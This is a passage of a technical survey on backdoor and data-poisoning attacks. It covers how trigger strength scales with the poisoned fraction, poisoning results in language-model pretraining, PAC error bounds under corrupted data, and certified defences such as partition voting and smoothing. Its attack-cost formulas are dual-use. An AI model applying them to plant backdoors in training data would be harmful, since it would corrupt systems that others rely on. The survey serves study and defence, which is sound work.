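The formula becomes simpler when η is small and the trigger lies along a principal direction of the data, in which clean inputs have standard deviation s:

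α* ≈ √((s² + λ/τ)/η).

With a weak penalty, the attacker's best training trigger has a strength of about s/√η, where s is the standard deviation and η is the fraction of the data that is poisoned. That is about 4.5 standard deviations if the attacker poisons 5% of the data, and ten times as much if they poison 0.05%.

The backdoor's effect peaks when the trigger used in training has intermediate strength. Training pushes the score of each poisoned example toward a target value, and that score is roughly the trigger's strength multiplied by the weight the model gives it. If the trigger is very weak, the poisoned examples barely differ from clean ones, so the model learns little from them. If it is very strong, a tiny weight is enough to classify them as the attacker wants, and that weight has little effect on an input with the smaller test trigger.

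The standard deviation s also affects the height of the peak. The less the clean data vary in a direction, the less they limit the weight the model learns there, so triggers in low-variance directions do the most damage.

Flynn and colleagues tested the effect of trigger strength on ResNet-18, using two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned. The trigger was a 2×2-pixel patch in a corner, and its strength at test time was fixed at 0.5. Averaged over 25 runs, attack success rose with the trigger's strength in training, peaked and then declined. Logistic regression on the same images also closely followed the theoretical curves.

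Clean accuracy rose steadily with the strength of the training trigger. Weakly triggered examples resemble ordinary examples with the wrong label, so they weaken what the model learns about the real difference between the classes. Strongly triggered examples are easy to separate and interfere less. As the trigger gets stronger, the model approaches one trained without them.

This recovery affects accuracy only because the training set is finite, so an analysis that assumes unlimited data would miss the effect. Making all the useful weights larger can change which side of the boundary an input falls on only if the model's weights also contain random errors that the useful ones must outweigh. In the CIFAR-10 calculation, which had about a third as many dimensions as training examples, these errors accounted for almost 20% of the variance in the model's scores.

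Clean test accuracy is even less informative to a defender because it is highest when the triggers in the poisoned training examples are most obvious.

### The price of using less poison

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) study how much stronger the trigger must be when the attacker poisons fewer examples. They use the same trigger strength in training and testing, and compare models that learn their features with models whose features are frozen. In a frozen-feature model, the internal representation of the data stays fixed and only a linear classifier on top is trained. Most modern neural networks learn their features during training.

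Their model of a network is a single unit,

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

trained with squared loss on two Gaussian classes. Setting β to zero leaves a linear classifier, which represents frozen features. To represent learned features, they point u in the direction that responds most strongly to the trigger and let training choose β. This is an idealisation, but when they trained u as well, it reached between 60% and 95% of the maximum response.

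In the linear model, the poisoned examples tilt the weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to ηα. A triggered input is shifted by α in that direction, so its score changes by an amount proportional to ηα². To keep the effect constant while η falls, the attacker needs

α ∝ η^(−1/2).

With learned features, the poison also switches on the squared term, with β proportional to ηα² when there is little poison. On a triggered input u·x is proportional to α, so the squared term contributes an amount proportional to ηα⁴. The requirement becomes

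α ∝ η^(−1/4).

If the attacker cuts the number of poisoned examples by a factor of 100, the trigger must be 10 times as strong (√100) for a model with frozen features, but only about 3.2 times as strong (the fourth root of 100) for a model with learned features.

The table shows results for a clean accuracy of 93% and a target success rate of 90%, calculated with the formulas for the small-η limit. Trigger strength is measured in standard deviations of the clean data along the trigger's direction. Seddik and Seddik define the poisoned fraction as a share of one of two equal classes, but the table gives it as a share of the whole training set.

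| Poisoned fraction η | Strength with frozen features | Strength with learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.005% | 251 | 18.8 |

As the trigger grows, the attack's success rate approaches the same ceiling in both models, about 98.5% in this example, so learning features does not raise the maximum. The ceiling exists because ordinary variation between inputs keeps some of them on the correct side of the boundary.

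The formulas also imply that triggers in low-variance directions are cheaper, in agreement with Wang and colleagues and Flynn and colleagues. (Seddik and Seddik's text states the reverse, but the definition of trigger strength in their equations divides by the variance.)

Experiments based on three image datasets gave exponents close to −1/2 and −1/4. For the main test, Seddik and Seddik drew artificial Gaussian data with averages and covariances estimated from the images, so it checks the mathematics more than behaviour on real pictures. They poisoned between 1% and 36% of one class, far from the fractions in language-model pretraining. A separate comparison of networks with frozen and learned features found that learned features allowed weaker triggers.

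In both models, the drop in clean accuracy is proportional to η² when η is small, so poisoning a tenth as much data does a hundredth of the damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) shows that the same scaling holds generally when the training loss is smooth and the clean model sits at its minimum. Poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to η, and near a minimum the loss grows with the square of the distance from it.

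Language models did not follow this pattern in experiments by Halder and colleagues, who corrupted part of the pretraining data, without planting a backdoor, and measured perplexity on clean text. The damage grew as a non-integer power of η, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. They corrupted a larger fraction of the data than backdoor attacks do, but the result is a reason to be careful about applying the η² law to language models.

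### Why the models seem to disagree about strong triggers

Flynn and colleagues find that strengthening the training trigger eventually weakens the attack, while Wang and colleagues, as well as Seddik and Seddik, find that a stronger trigger makes the attack more effective. The results differ because of what happens at test time.

The trigger's effect on an input is the weight the model has learned for that direction, multiplied by the strength of the test trigger. For a linear model with squared loss, the weight is proportional to α/(α*² + α²). With a fixed test trigger, the effect follows the same curve, so it peaks at α* and then falls. If the test trigger is equal to the training trigger, multiplying by α gives

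α²/(α*² + α²),

which keeps rising towards 1. For a small poisoned fraction and a weak penalty on the weights, this is the same expression that Seddik and Seddik derive for frozen features.

Suppose the attacker poisons 1% of the data and clean inputs have a standard deviation of 1 in the trigger's direction, so α* is about 10. The table shows the effect as a share of the maximum an attacker could approach by strengthening both triggers together.

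| Training trigger | Effect with a test trigger of 5 | Effect with a test trigger equal to the training trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 25% | 50% |
| 20 | 20% | 80% |
| 50 | 10% | 96% |

If an attacker is limited to a trigger of strength 5 at test time, training with a trigger of strength 10 helps a little, but training with a much stronger one hurts. An attacker who can use a trigger of any strength at test time has no reason to stop making it stronger, except the risk that someone will notice it.

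### The gap between the theory and language models

Seddik and Seddik present their result as a theoretical counterpart to Souly and colleagues' finding that a backdoor needs a roughly constant number of poisoned documents, but it explains only part of that finding. If the attacker keeps 250 documents while the training set grows from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens, the poisoned fraction falls by a factor of about 22. The trigger would then have to be 2.2 times as strong with learned features, or 4.7 times as strong with frozen ones. Souly and colleagues, however, used the same trigger string for every model. For a trigger of fixed strength, the formula requires poisoning a fixed fraction of the data, so the number of poisoned documents would grow in proportion to the training set.

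An unused direction is a more promising explanation, since a string that never appears in ordinary text resembles a direction in which clean data do not vary. But even then, the result depends on how the learner limits its weights. Suppose m poisoned examples of length r all lie along an unused direction, and the learner uses the loss from the one-poison theorem. That loss adds up errors over all examples, and the classifier fits the poison fully when

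r ≥ 1/√(Cm).

Only the number of poisoned examples matters, and more clean data make no difference. If the learner instead averages the loss over the training set and keeps a fixed penalty λ, as in the model of Flynn and colleagues, the condition is

r ≥ √(λ/η),

and the fraction matters again. Clean data do not oppose the backdoor directly in this case, but they make up more of the average, so the poison counts for less against the penalty.

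Language models learn through a long series of small updates, and neither formula describes that process. Informally, each poisoned document pushes the weights towards the backdoor once, and documents without the trigger may do little to push them back. This would suggest that a backdoor needs a constant number of poisoned documents, however large the training set. It also fits with what Souly and colleagues suspect, that successive updates on poisoned data are what matter. But they also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, so clean documents do have some effect.

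The theorems mostly concern classifiers with two labels and triggers whose strength the attacker can adjust. It is unclear what strength would mean for a trigger that is a string of characters, since the string is either in the text or not. Wang and colleagues extend their result on unused directions to generative models, but again for a fixed fraction of poisoned examples, and they tested it on a model that generates handwritten digits.

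None of these theories explains why 250 documents were enough when 100 were not, or how the number needed should grow with the complexity of the behaviour. They also do not predict the effect of model size that Hu and colleagues measured. With the same 100 billion tokens and 0.1% poison, the file-path backdoor worked on 13.1% of prompts in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The theories do not cover the later training that turns a language model into an assistant either, which almost erased one of these backdoors and left another largely intact.

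## What error rates can a learner guarantee when some training data are corrupted?

If an attacker corrupts a fraction η of the training data without knowing which input the model will face, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is between about η/2 and 2η, depending on the type of corruption and on whether the learner may randomize its predictions. If the attacker knows the test input, the best guarantee weakens to an error of order dη, where d is the VC dimension, or to an excess error of order √(dη) if no hypothesis in the class is always right. These rates hold for the worst possible corruption, but they limit errors only on inputs drawn from the data distribution D, so a backdoor can work every time without violating them.

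### Attackers who do not know the test input

Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985, a year after the PAC model. With probability 1−η, a training example is drawn from D and correctly labeled. With probability η, the attacker supplies any input with any label. The attacker cannot choose which examples to replace, because they are selected at random. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) removed that restriction. A nasty attacker sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to corrupt, so it can remove the most informative ones.

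ERM can handle both malicious and nasty noise if the true concept is in the class. The true concept is wrong only on corrupted examples, so the hypothesis h that ERM chooses makes at most ηm training errors in a sample of m. It is therefore wrong on at most a fraction η/(1−η) of the (1−η)m clean examples. Under malicious noise, the clean examples are still random draws from D, so with enough data this also limits the risk. Under nasty noise, the attacker chooses which examples to remove, so the remaining clean examples are no longer random draws from D. Then h could be wrong on ηm of them and on all ηm original examples that the attacker replaced, which gives an error rate of 2η.

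A deterministic hypothesis can't, in general, guarantee an error below η/(1−η) when an attacker controls a fraction η of the training examples. Kearns and Li proved this for malicious noise in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), using a two-concept argument. In a simplified form, concepts c₁ and c₂ disagree only on one input u, which the data distribution D produces with probability ε. If c₁ is true, honest examples show u with c₁'s label at a rate of (1−η)ε, and the attacker adds copies of u with c₂'s label at a rate of η. If c₂ is true, the attacker does the reverse. When η = (1−η)ε, the learner sees u with each label equally often in both cases, so it can't tell which concept is true, however much data it has. Whichever label its hypothesis gives u is wrong under one of the two concepts, and the error is then ε = η/(1−η).

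For nasty noise, suppose D produces u with probability 2η. The attacker uses up the budget by changing the label on half of the copies of u, and the error is 2η.

A hypothesis that labels u by a fair coin toss would be wrong there only half the time. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that randomised hypotheses can halve the error under malicious noise, to ½·η/(1−η). The best earlier result with a realistic sample size, from 1999, was 6/7 of the deterministic rate. Under nasty noise, the optimal error falls from 2η to 3η/2, or to η if the learner knows D. Deterministic hypotheses can achieve the same improvement when no single input is likely to appear repeatedly in the sample.

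These rates don't account for computing time, and an exhaustive search for the hypothesis with the fewest errors can take far too long. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) show that any fast learner that handles malicious noise on every distribution can be converted into a fast learner that handles nasty noise at the same rate η, with about η more error. For fast learners designed for one known distribution, the tolerable rates of malicious and nasty noise can differ by any constant factor, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

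### Raising the error on one chosen input

An attacker who knows the test input can choose every corruption to cause an error on it. In *p*-tampering, each training example has probability η (the *p* of the name) of being open to replacement, and every replacement must be correctly labelled. The attacker works through the examples in order, without seeing later ones, and favours replacements that make the trained model more likely to make a mistake on the chosen input.

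Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, calculate the effect exactly. For a deterministic learner that gets the chosen input wrong with probability μ over random training sets, the attack raises this to

μ/(1 − η(1−μ)).

The odds of a mistake grow by a factor of 1/(1−η). If μ and η are both 10%, the error rises only to 11%. *p*-tampering without a chosen target cannot prevent PAC learning in the realizable case, because the untouched examples are still random draws and enough of them rule out every bad hypothesis. The replacements are correctly labelled, so they never rule out the true concept. If the attacker can choose which examples to replace, learning may become impossible, as it can with the deletions studied by Diochnos and colleagues.

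An attacker who sees the whole training set can do much more. Mahloujifar and colleagues apply concentration of measure to training sets instead of test inputs, and count the distance between two training sets as the number of examples that differ. The training sets on which a deterministic learner gets the chosen input wrong have total probability μ. By concentration, nearly every other training set is close to one of them. The attacker can raise the error from μ to at least 1−γ by replacing

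√(m · ln(1/(μγ)))

examples, again with correctly labelled ones. With a million examples, about 3,000 replacements, or 0.3% of the data, raise an error of 1% to 99%. With 100 million examples, 0.03% is enough.

The attack works only if the learner has some chance of error on the chosen input before poisoning, and a learner can be designed to make that chance very small. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, prove that every PAC learnable class remains learnable in the realizable case if the poisoned fraction tends to zero as the sample grows. Their learner trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes a vote. On most inputs, the probability μ of a wrong vote can be so small that ln(1/μ) is large, and the concentration attack must then replace many more training examples.

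Gao and colleagues show that half-spaces are no longer PAC learnable if the attacker can corrupt a fixed fraction of the data, since the error does not go to zero. In their experiments, more accurate models such as convolutional networks were often easier to attack this way, and two common kinds of regularisation didn't help.

### The price of a known target

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for a fixed η, the optimal error rate in the realizable case is Θ(dη), meaning dη up to constant factors.

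To see where the factor d comes from, suppose a class can label ten inputs in every possible way. Nine of them are rare, each with a probability just under η, and the tenth makes up the rest of D. If the test input is rare, the attacker replaces every training example of it with a copy of the common input. The learner then has no evidence about the test input's label and is wrong half the time if the labels were chosen at random. With η = 0.1%, the nine rare inputs make up 0.9% of D, so the error is about 0.45%. An attacker who didn't know the test input could erase only one of the nine rare inputs from the training data.

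The matching learner splits the data into about 7ηm blocks, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. The attacker can change ηm examples, so it can corrupt at most one block in seven. For the vote to be wrong on an input, at least 1/2 − 1/7, or about 36%, of all the models must err on it despite being trained on clean blocks. If a model trained on a clean block errs with probability q on a random input, the vote is wrong on at most a fraction 2.8q of inputs.

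Each block has about 1/(7η) examples, and a good learner trained on k examples has error of order d/k, so q is of order 7dη. The constants matter in practice. With d = 10 and η = 0.001, dη is only 1%, but a block has about 143 examples, q could be around 7%, and the bound on the vote's error is about 20%.

### Guessing a poisoned coin

A game with a single coin shows what the attacker can do when no hypothesis is always right. The coin lands heads with some unknown probability p. The learner sees n tosses and predicts the next one. The attacker knows how the next toss will land and may change a fraction η of the n tosses before the learner sees them. Without an attacker, the lowest possible error is the smaller of p and 1−p.

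Deterministic learners do very badly at this game. Suppose the coin is fair, n is a million, η is 0.001 and the learner predicts whichever side came up more often. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 500, and the attacker can change 1,000 tosses, so it can force the wrong prediction about 98% of the time, while the best possible error is 50%. Other deterministic rules fail in the same way. As p goes from 0 to 1, any sensible rule reaches a point where it predicts heads half the time, and there the attacker needs only about √n changes to get either prediction. Hanneke and colleagues conclude that an attacker can force a deterministic learner to at least about twice the error of the best hypothesis.

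Randomness solves this problem. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner that picks k tosses at random from the poisoned sample and predicts their majority. With k = 1,000, the learner draws about one changed toss on average. One toss decides the majority only when the count is nearly tied, so the attacker adds at most about 2.5 percentage points of error. Using fewer tosses also makes mistakes more likely even without an attacker, but these add at most about 0.5 points. The error added by the attacker is proportional to η√k, and the error added by using fewer tosses is proportional to 1/√k. The two balance when k is about 1/η, and both are then of order √η.

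No learner can improve on the square root. Let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts heads after seeing unpoisoned tosses of a coin with bias p.

1. At p = ½ + √η, predicting tails costs an extra 2√η. If the learner's excess error without poison is at most √η/2, F must be at least 3/4 there. By the same reasoning it must be at most 1/4 at ½ − √η.
2. F therefore rises by at least 1/2 over an interval of length 2√η. If we cut the interval into 1/√η steps of length 2η, F rises by at least √η/2 on one of them.
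3. The attacker chooses the coin whose bias is in the middle of that step. If the last toss is heads, the attacker changes the others so that they look like tosses from the lower end of the step. If it is tails, they look like tosses from the upper end.
4. The learner's excess error is then at least about half the rise, or √η/4.

For η = 0.001 this is a little under 0.8 points, compared with the 3 points that the sampling learner guarantees.

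With d coins, each appears in only 1/d of the sample. The attacker knows which coin the learner must predict and uses every corruption on that coin's examples, so a fraction dη of them is poisoned and the excess error is of order √(dη). The proof draws each coin's bias at random so that the learner can't infer one coin's bias from the others. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the √(dη) rate is optimal for every class of VC dimension d, up to logarithmic factors. More data does not remove the error, because one fixed distribution can force it at infinitely many sample sizes.

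For a class of N hypotheses, the learner picks each hypothesis with probability proportional to exp(−tL), where L is the hypothesis's error rate on the training set and t = √(ln N/η). Poison can change L by at most η, so it changes each hypothesis's weight by a factor of at most e^(tη), where tη is only √(η ln N). Because the learner picks at random, its training error is on average higher than the best hypothesis's, but by at most (ln N)/t, which also equals √(η ln N). For infinite classes, the learner picks from a finite set of representative hypotheses.

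### When the attacker sees the random bits

If the attacker knows in advance which 1,000 tosses the sampling learner will pick, the attacker can rewrite all of them, because its budget is also 1,000.

Chornomaz and colleagues avoid this with a learner that first calculates the probability v that a random selection would predict heads, then draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and predicts heads if r is at most v. The attacker can still move v by only about 2.5 percentage points. Even an attacker who knows r can change the prediction only when r falls between the old and new values of v, which happens about 2.5% of the time. The guarantee is therefore the same as when the bits are secret. This requires the coin's bias to be fixed before the learner draws r. An attacker who could choose the coin after seeing r would choose one for which v is close to r, and the learner would be as weak as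 a deterministic one.

### The rates compared

The table gives the rates for d = 10 and η = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms in the last two rows.

| Attack | Learner | Optimal rate | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | Deterministic | η/(1−η) | 0.10% |
| Malicious noise | Randomised | ½·η/(1−η) | 0.05% |
| Nasty noise | Deterministic | 2η | 0.20% |
| Nasty noise | Randomised | 3η/2 | 0.15% |
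| Instance-targeted, realizable | Deterministic | dη | 1% |
| Instance-targeted, agnostic | Randomised | √(dη) above the best hypothesis | 10% |

The last value is only a rough guide. The constants that Chornomaz and colleagues prove give a lower bound of 0.28% on the excess error and an upper bound above 100%. For d = 10, their upper bound improves on tossing a coin only when the attacker controls fewer than about one in 12 million examples.

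### Unlimited examples with correct labels

All these rates depend on a limit on the share of poisoned data. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke, Qian and Shao, 2021) removes that limit but requires the poisoned examples to be correctly labelled. As Hanneke and colleagues describe it, the attacker knows the test input and may add any number of such examples, including inputs that D would never produce. Gao and colleagues report that the paper has both positive and negative results on PAC learnability.

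A one-dimensional example shows how a learner can limit the damage from such an attack. Suppose the true concept labels a number positive if it is above some threshold, and the learner may output any threshold that fits the data. Adding correctly labelled examples can only narrow the gap between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one. With 1,000 examples drawn from D, that gap contains about 0.2% of D's probability on average, so the learner's average error rate is at most about 0.2%, however many examples the attacker adds.

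Such an attacker can do more against richer classes. In the two-dimensional spam example, the filters that fit real mail have the form sign(x₁ + a·x₂). The attacker could add any amount of marked legitimate mail, correctly labeled. This rules out filters that block marked legitimate mail, but the true concept (a = 0) and the backdoored filter (a = 2) both still fit all the training data. ERM might choose either, whereas adding marked spam labeled legitimate would force it to choose a backdoored filter.

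### Do these guarantees cover backdoors?

These guarantees don't cover backdoor attacks, because all the theorems assume that the test input is drawn from D. Even an instance-targeted attacker, who may know the test input, cannot alter it. In the spam example, the backdoored filter satisfies every bound in the table because it labels all real mail correctly, yet it sends marked spam to the inbox.

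The guarantees cover a trigger only if it also occurs naturally, and like the PAC bound on clean data, they are weak for rare inputs. If 0.5% of real messages are spam that happens to carry the mark, a filter with a total error of 1% could be wrong on all of them. Guaranteeing at most 10% error on marked spam would require a total error of at most 0.05%. Under nasty noise, with an error of 2η, that allows at most 250 poisoned examples in a million. For an instance-targeted attacker and d = 10, it allows about 50, even ignoring constants.

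The two-concept argument shows that the worst case can be a backdoor. Let c₁ be the true concept, and let c₂ differ from it only in labelling marked spam as legitimate. If the attacker adds marked spam labelled "not spam" as often as correctly labelled marked spam appears, no learner can tell which concept is true. The attacker needs less poison when the trigger is rarer in real mail. If marked spam makes up 0.5% of real mail, for example, a poisoned fraction of about 0.5% is enough.

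A guarantee for patched inputs would need two things. The first is stability, meaning that a small amount of poison must not change predictions on those inputs by much. For a finite class, the exponential weighting of Chornomaz and colleagues provides this stability, which ERM lacks. Their theorem concerns inputs from D, but the limit on how much poison can change the weights doesn't depend on the input. With 1,000 hypotheses and η = 0.0001, poison can change the probability of any prediction, including predictions on marked spam, by at most about 5 percentage points.

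The second requirement is that a learner trained on clean data classifies triggered inputs correctly. PAC theory does not guarantee this, because it treats all hypotheses that fit D as equally good. If half the filters that fit real mail let marked spam through, exponential weighting lets about half of that spam through even without an attacker.

The same condition applies to voting over blocks. The limit of 2.8q also holds for triggered inputs if q is the error rate on those inputs for a model trained on a clean block. If the models are linear filters that may use any weight a, q could be 100% for marked spam. If each model uses the smallest weights that fit its block, every clean block gives a = 0, and the models trained on poisoned blocks are outvoted. This protection comes from the preference for small weights, which happens to work against this trigger.

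Some existing work partly addresses backdoor attacks. Hanneke and colleagues mention subpopulation attacks, in which the attacker knows only the group of inputs that the test input will come from. Inputs containing the trigger are such a group if they occur naturally. Diochnos and colleagues extend PAC learning to hybrid attacks, in which the attacker poisons the training data and then changes the test input. Their main theorem is an impossibility result, but it concerns attackers who can tailor the change to each input after training, so it does not rule out a guarantee against a trigger chosen in advance.

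## Can a prediction be certified against poisoned training data?

A learner can often produce a certificate, which is a proof that no corruption of the training data within a stated budget could have changed its prediction on a given test input. Unlike the average error rates in the previous section, a certificate applies to a single input, wherever it came from, so a company can compute one for a marked spam message as easily as for an ordinary email.

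### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data among several models and takes a vote, much as the learner of Hanneke and colleagues does. Each poisoned example is therefore used to train only one model. The method has three steps.

1. A hash function turns the contents of each training example into a number. The remainder after dividing that number by k decides which of k parts the example joins.
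2. The owner trains one model on each part.
3. All k models classify the test input, and the label with the most votes wins. In a tie, the label with the lower index wins.

The hash must depend only on the example, because otherwise inserting one example could move others into different parts. Training also has to be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed. Inserting or deleting an example then changes only one part, and therefore only one model and at most one vote.

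Suppose the company splits its 46,000 emails into k = 250 parts of about 184 each. A marked message arrives, and 170 models label it "spam" while 80 label it "not spam". At worst, each poisoned email changes one vote from "spam" to "not spam", which reduces the lead of 90 by two. After 44 such changes the vote is 126 to 124, and the message is still labeled "spam". The 45th change ties the vote at 125. If "not spam" has the lower index, it wins the tie, so the certificate is 44. If "not spam" had instead led 170 to 80, it would have kept its win in a tie, and the certificate would have been 45.

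In general, if label c wins with n_c votes, the certificate is

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + 1[c′ < c]))/2⌋,

where the maximum covers all other labels c′, and 1[c′ < c] is 1 if c′ would win a tie against c and 0 otherwise. The budget counts insertions and deletions. Altering an email counts as one of each, because the altered version may land in a different part, so a certificate of 44 covers 22 alterations.

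The company can do this calculation on data that may already contain poison. If its training set differs from the clean one by at most 44 insertions and deletions, a model trained on the clean set would have made the same prediction.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on three image datasets. In the table, the median certificate is the largest number of insertions and deletions at which at least half of all test images are both correctly classified and certified.

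| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST (digits) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
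| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

A certificate can never exceed k/2, where k is the number of parts, so large certificates need many parts. But more parts mean less data for each model. A model can learn something about digits from 20 examples, but splitting CIFAR-10 into 250 parts leaves each model only 200 photographs, which is too few. The models then disagree so much that the median certificate is lower than with 50 parts.

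Later methods use the same data more effectively. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each example in several models according to a fixed pattern. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round in which every model votes for one of the two leading labels, so models that first voted for other labels still affect the result. This gives larger certificates but slightly lowers ordinary accuracy.

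Such improvements may have a limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to get an input right, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

### Random subsamples

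In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) use bagging, a standard way of combining models. They train each model on s examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the n training examples. Let p₁ be the probability that such a model gives the test input the most likely label, and p₂ the probability that it gives the second most likely label.

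If the attacker alters r examples, a subsample misses all of them with probability (1 − r/n)^s. The attacker can therefore influence at most a share 1 − (1 − r/n)^s of the models, and in the worst case moves all of that share from the leader to the runner-up. The answer stays the same as long as twice this share is less than p₁ − p₂, which means

r < n · (1 − (1 − (p₁ − p₂)/2)^(1/s)).

With 60,000 digits, subsamples of 100 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the certificate covers up to 305 altered examples. With subsamples of 30, it would cover about 1,000, but each model would be less accurate. Jia and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the base models, no one can use p₁ and p₂ alone to certify bagging against more altered examples.

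On MNIST, with subsamples of 100, the certified accuracy was 91.1%, meaning that 91.1% of test images were both correctly classified and certified against 100 altered, inserted or deleted training examples. The guarantee is statistical because the owner has to estimate p₁ and p₂ from a finite number of models, here 1,000. With 99.9% confidence, every certificate issued for the 10,000 test images is valid.

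### Noise in the training data

A third approach hides the trigger in noise. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that existing smoothing methods had "limited effectiveness" on a subset of MNIST. Weber, Xu and colleagues developed the idea further in *RAB* (2020). They make many copies of the training set, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every example in each copy, train a model on each copy and have the models vote. A small trigger barely changes the distribution of the noisy training sets, so it can change only a small share of the votes.

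Suppose r poisoned examples all contain the same trigger, a shift δ. The vote on a triggered test input is the same as it would have been without those shifts if

‖δ‖ < σ/(2√r) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Four times as many poisoned examples halve the permitted length.

For σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the limit is 0.64/√r. A trigger of length 0.1, the size that Weber and colleagues tested, is covered for up to 41 poisoned examples. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one dark pixel fully bright is a shift of length 1, about the size of the bright-pixel trigger that Gu and colleagues used in their digit experiment. With this vote, the guarantee would not cover even one image poisoned with a shift of length 1.

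Weber and colleagues counted only triggered inputs that had fooled an undefended model. They certified the correct answer for 23% to 24% of these on MNIST, about 24% on CIFAR-10 and 9% to 16% on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. The models were pretrained networks, fine-tuned on very little data (60 digits, for example). On a spam dataset they used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which let them calculate the vote exactly without training many models, and certified 33% to 42% of such inputs. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by less than four percentage points in every test.

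The guarantee doesn't fully cover dirty-label attacks, because it compares the poisoned training set with one that lacks the trigger but keeps the attacker's labels. In the spam example, the certificate would show that the marks made no difference, but the relabelled spam could still have done harm. Weber and colleagues say that their method doesn't protect against label flipping.

### Stable or correct?

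Voting and smoothing certify that a prediction is stable under poisoning, but not that it is correct. A filter that labels every message "not spam", whatever its training data, would receive a certificate with an unlimited budget for every message, because no poison can change its answers. Many of those answers would still be wrong. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) uses a constant classifier like this to separate stability from correctness. Experimenters can check certified answers against known labels, as in the certified accuracies above, but a company has no known label for a new message.

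A robustly reliable learner gives each input a label y and a level η. It guarantees that y is correct if the true concept c belongs to the class H and the attacker has corrupted at most a fraction η of the training set. The guarantee covers any input, including one that D never produces. As in the error-region definition, "correct" means that y matches c on the input as it stands.

To classify x, the learner finds the lowest training error that any hypothesis in H can reach while labelling x "spam", and the lowest error while labelling it "not spam". An ordinary ERM algorithm can find each error if the learner adds enough copies of x with the required label to the training set. The learner outputs the label with the lower error, or abstains if the errors are equal. The prediction's level is the higher of the two errors, minus 1/m for a training set of m examples.

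The guarantee holds because c errs only on corrupted examples, so its training error is at most η if the attacker stays within the budget. Every hypothesis that gives x the other label has training error above η, so c must label x as y.

In the two-dimensional spam example, with filters of the form sign(x₁ + a·x₂), suppose 460 of 46,000 training emails are marked spam mislabelled as "not spam", spread evenly over x₁ from −1 to 0. A new marked spam message then arrives at (−0.5, 1). Filters with a > 1 classify it as "not spam" and make no training errors. Only filters with a < 0.5 classify it as "spam", and the best of these misclassifies about half the poison, or 230 emails. The learner therefore outputs "not spam" with a level of just under 0.5%.

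That answer is wrong, but the guarantee still holds, because the attacker corrupted 1% of the data and the guarantee covered only budgets below 0.5%. A company that wants protection against 1% poison would treat the answer as an abstention. An attacker can reduce the budget the learner guarantees against, but cannot make it guarantee a wrong answer for a budget that covers the actual poison.

Balcan and colleagues also show exactly how much any such learner can certify. A learner can certify an input for budget η only if all hypotheses that differ from c on at most a fraction 2η of the clean training set agree on that input. Otherwise, by the two-concept argument, the attacker can relabel half of the training examples on which c and a disagreeing hypothesis differ, and no learner can tell which of the two is true. For linear classifiers on inputs spread evenly over a nine-dimensional ball,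 with 1% of the data poisoned and a large enough training set, the learner can certify more than 80% of inputs.

Predictions on triggered inputs are much harder to certify. If the memorization capacity for the attacker's trigger is at least one, the learner must abstain on triggered inputs even when all its training data are clean. Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, point out the same problem for flexible classes in general, where two perfect hypotheses may disagree on almost any given input. They propose a regularised version of the guarantee that can still certify some predictions in such cases.

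Assuming that c is simple would help in the spam example. If the company knew that the true filter's value of a was between −0.1 and 0.1, every candidate would label the message at (−0.5, 1) "spam", however much poison the training set contained. But the company would have to learn this from a source other than its data. Even the assumption that c belongs to H is hard to justify for real tasks. Balcan and colleagues extend their results to the agnostic case, in which a prediction the learner guarantees can be wrong only if every low-error hypothesis in the class is also wrong on that input.

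### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

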